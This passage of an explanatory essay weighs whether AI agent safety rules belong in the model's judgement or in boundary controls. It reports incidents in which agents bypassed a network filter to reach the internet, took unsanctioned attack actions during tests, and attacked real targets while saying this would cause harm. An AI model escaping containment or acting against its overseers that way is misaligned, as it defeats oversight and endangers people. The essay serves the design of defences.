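The agents stayed within their sandbox, but its configuration allowed far more than the task needed, since they needed the internet only to download tools. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to conclude that it couldn't solve the task within the rules. The unsanctioned actions began on 25 July, and the institute's general security monitoring raised the alarm on 28 July. Staff then shut down all the runs within an hour.

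AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests and promised to control internet access more tightly, monitor tests while they run and reconsider how it designs them. Staff now have to justify internet access for each test instead of granting it by default. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reported on 1 October that the institute had made the promised changes and could resume most of its testing.

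Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that on 20 September an agent in a training run had to identify the author of a blog post using a stored copy of the web. OpenAI had meant to block all internet access, but when the agent's searches failed, it found a route that the network filter did not cover and sent questions to a public chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert, but the run did not stop automatically as it should have. Staff stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert.

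OpenAI's safety case, its written argument that the training was safe, had assumed the model could not reach the live internet. The company also said its reward signal had correctly penalised this behaviour. The model was still in training, so the penalty may not have had its full effect, but neither the training nor the boundary prevented the connection.

OpenAI abandoned that training run and paused all training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. It added blocks at two independent layers. It also had other agents attack its training environment. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*, these agents found weaknesses in almost every service that still had some outside connection.

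OpenAI resumed training on 1 October without live internet access. To preserve some of the lost usefulness, it built an "offline world" of stored web pages where agents can practise browsing (Engadget, *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*). It keeps testing this containment by having teams of its strongest models try to reach the live internet (OpenAI, *Managing frontier AI risk*, 2026). Even before the September incident, OpenAI had reported that tighter security brought "great cost and delays to frontier research".

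The boundary control "no refund exceeds $100" is much closer to a guarantee than "the model cannot reach the internet". A refund cap is one comparison in one service, which an engineer can check in an afternoon, while the boundary around a large training cluster depends on many services, any of which may have an undiscovered flaw. Adding a second block around the cluster helps only to the extent that the two blocks don't share a flaw.

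### The case for limits outside the model

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that defences against misuse belong mainly outside the model because the model often lacks the information to recognise misuse. A phishing email may mention an urgent deadline and ask the reader to open a link, just as an ordinary office email might. The harm is in the linked page, which the model never receives. A model could be sure of refusing phishing emails only if it refused to write emails at all. A scanner at the recipient's end can check the link.

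They apply the argument less strongly to accidents and prompt injection. They make an exception for content that is harmful whatever anyone does with it, such as child sexual abuse material, which models should refuse to produce. They think training models to behave well is useful but addresses only part of the problem.

One of their examples has become less convincing. They played down the risk that models could help make biological weapons, arguing that the information was already online and the laboratory work was the hard part. Anthropic has since held back models partly because it did not consider its misuse filters good enough.

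*AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a reply, accepts several of their points but rejects any general claim that rules out safety measures at a particular level. It argues that some measures make sense in the model and others in the system or the setting where people use it.

The argument about missing information can also favour the model. The payment service receives an order number and an amount, while the agent has read the complaint and looked at the photo of the tear, so the agent has more information about whether the customer deserves a refund. The provider may have information that both lack. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that hundreds of requests from one account reveal more about a user's intentions than a single request.

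Kim and colleagues make an argument that does not depend on information. However well developers train a robot's model, it may fail in an unfamiliar situation, and if the model is the only safeguard, nothing stops the robot from acting on the mistake. They also think most safeguards outside the model are too narrow, because each covers only one kind of danger. Their design has one gate that screens the robot's plans and sends bad ones back, and another that checks each movement just before the robot makes it. They acknowledge that the first gate can also fail on unfamiliar plans, because it often has to use a trained model itself.

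Pan and colleagues recommend that a company describe an agent's work as carefully as it would for a junior employee, but limit the agent's authority as if it were an untrusted program. They accept that training on principles can encourage good conduct, but they don't want the model to be the control that the company is accountable for.

### The case for judgement inside the model

Companies that train models put more weight on judgement because written rules don't cover every situation. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, mainly explains why Claude should act in certain ways. Anthropic expects a model to handle unforeseen cases better if it has learned the reasons.

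The company also worries about how narrow rules generalise. If it trained Claude always to recommend professional help when a conversation turned to emotions, even when this didn't help the person, Claude might learn a broader tendency to protect itself instead of helping people. The insecure-code experiments on emergent misalignment make this a reasonable concern.

Anthropic favours judgement but allows for that judgement being wrong. It kept firm rules for a few especially high-stakes cases. It also wants Claude, during this period of AI development, to prioritise not undermining appropriate human oversight, because current models may have mistaken beliefs or flawed values.

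OpenAI gave a similar reason in October 2026 when it reorganised its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave: more capable models need judgement in situations their instructions don't cover. A model should serve what people value and normally treat their instructions as the clearest sign of what that is, but OpenAI still sets firm boundaries.

The AISI incident provides some evidence that a model's disposition matters. When Anthropic replayed the most serious run from a chosen point, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of the replays, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models (Kumari, *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*, 2026). The permissions were much the same, so most of the difference must come from the models. These rates don't apply to ordinary use, because Anthropic started from a point where an attack had already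 happened once. Anthropic said that its models' behaviour "remains a critical part" of its approach to safety (quoted in The Indian Express, *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*, 2026).

The same incident is also a warning against relying on judgement alone, because a model can correctly say that an action would cause harm and still take it. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes simulated versions of the test in which Mythos 5 often attacked even in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. It also frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. Models from other companies showed similar problems to a lesser degree.

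AISI (2026) concludes that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the models in it behave as expected. But the institute is also studying the models' alignment, because companies increasingly give them long, unsupervised tasks.

### What official guidance asks for

The December 2025 article on prompt injection from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre is among the most relevant official guidance for a company like the shop. The article recommends limiting the damage a successful attack can do, but this is not a legal requirement.

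The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a voluntary framework for managing AI risk in 2023. Pan and colleagues summarise its four parts as assigning responsibility, describing the setting in which a company will use the system, testing and monitoring the system, and reducing the risks the company finds. NIST also issued a draft in 2026 on how to design and interpret such tests. The framework gives a company a process to follow but doesn't settle whether a refund limit belongs in the prompt or the payment service.

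AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (12 October 2026) is for companies that develop the most capable models, and AISI says it is not intended to impose requirements. A principle in AISI's August incident report applies more widely: good containment should hold even if a model tests its limits. For other organisations, the incident report mainly recommends ordinary cybersecurity and caution with code from outside.

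### Four questions for each rule

None of this guidance assigns individual rules to the model or the boundary, so the company has to do that itself. It can ask four questions about each rule.

1. Can the company state the rule in terms of actions that software can observe, such as which tool the agent calls, who receives a message or where a piece of data came from? If only part of the rule fits, that part can go into code and the rest stays with the model.
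2. How bad is one breach, and can anyone reverse it? If the company can't afford a single breach, the rule needs a boundary control. If nobody can write a suitable check, the agent should not have the tool.
3. How often does the situation arise? A model that breaks a rule once in 10,000 cases will do so about once in 1,000 years if the case comes up ten times a year, and 100 times a year if it comes up a million times.
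4. What does it cost to block or delay legitimate actions?

The company can combine the answers in a rough calculation. Let q be the chance that an action is harmful, H the cost of the harm and C the cost of holding up a legitimate action. A check that catches every harmful action is worth having if:

```
q × H  >  (1 − q) × C
```

Suppose an assistant handles a manager's email, and 1 in 2,000 of the files it sends outside the company goes to the wrong person, at an average cost of $20,000. The expected harm is $10 per file. If approving each file costs $2 of the manager's time, approval is worthwhile even if the manager catches only half of the mistakes. For ordinary replies, suppose that 1 in 1,000 is misleading and does $50 of harm. The expected harm is 5 cents per reply, so a $2 approval would waste money.

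The calculation is unreliable for rare disasters because estimates of q can be wrong by more than a factor of ten. Decisions about those disasters should be based on the answer to the second question.

The table applies the four questions to five rules for the email assistant.

| Rule | Where it belongs | What risk remains |
|---|---|---|
| Never permanently delete an email | Permissions: the assistant can archive emails but not delete them | It archives an urgent email and nobody notices |
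| Send company files to outsiders only with approval | A coded check on the recipient and the attachment, then the manager's approval | The manager approves the wrong file, or the assistant copies its contents into a message |
| Do not act on instructions in strangers' emails | Data-flow control: a separate copy of the model reads these emails and can only draft a reply to the sender | Hidden text distorts the reply |
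| Do not commit the company to a price or contract | Training and the prompt, with a filter that holds suspicious drafts | The model makes a commitment in words that the filter misses |
| Do not mislead anyone | The model's judgement, with a coded check of meeting times against the calendar | Some misleading replies still go out |

The first rule is the easiest to place because software can recognise a deletion, the deletion may be irreversible, and the assistant rarely needs to delete anything. This limit would have protected the inbox of Summer Yue, the Meta researcher whose agent lost her instruction to ask before acting.

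How well the second rule works depends on how often the manager has to decide. The manager has time to look at each of three files a day, but would start approving requests out of habit if there were 50 a day.

The third rule makes the assistant less useful. The copy that reads strangers' emails has no access to the calendar, so it can't suggest a time for a meeting, and the manager has to answer those emails personally. In exchange, an instruction hidden in a stranger's email cannot reach the manager's other mail.

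The fourth rule is hard to express in code because people can agree to a price in too many ways to list. Suppose the assistant writes 250 emails a year about prices or contracts and wrongly commits the company in one of every 50, or five a year. If the filter catches four out of five, about one gets through each year. The company should measure the filter on emails that the model got wrong, since the filter and the model may share weaknesses.

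The last rule applies to every email. If 1 in 1,000 emails is misleading, an assistant that sends 12,500 a year will send about 12 or 13 misleading ones. The manager can reread a random sample to estimate this rate and correct the mistakes that turn up.

Rules enforced at the boundary should usually appear in the prompt as well, so that the assistant doesn't waste effort on blocked actions. The prompt should also give the assistant an acceptable way to stop. The OpenAI agent looked for a way around the network filter after its permitted searches failed, and AISI suspects that nearly impossible tasks make agents more likely to break rules. Pan and colleagues recommend counting it as a success when a system recognises that it can't support a conclusion and refers the matter to a person.

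The company also has to repeat some of this work after every change. Pan and colleagues warn that test results may no longer apply once a developer changes the model, the prompt or a tool. If the company switches to a new model, the assistant still can't delete emails, but the company would have to measure again how often the assistant misleads people or makes commitments. A new tool could also give the assistant a way around the first three rules.
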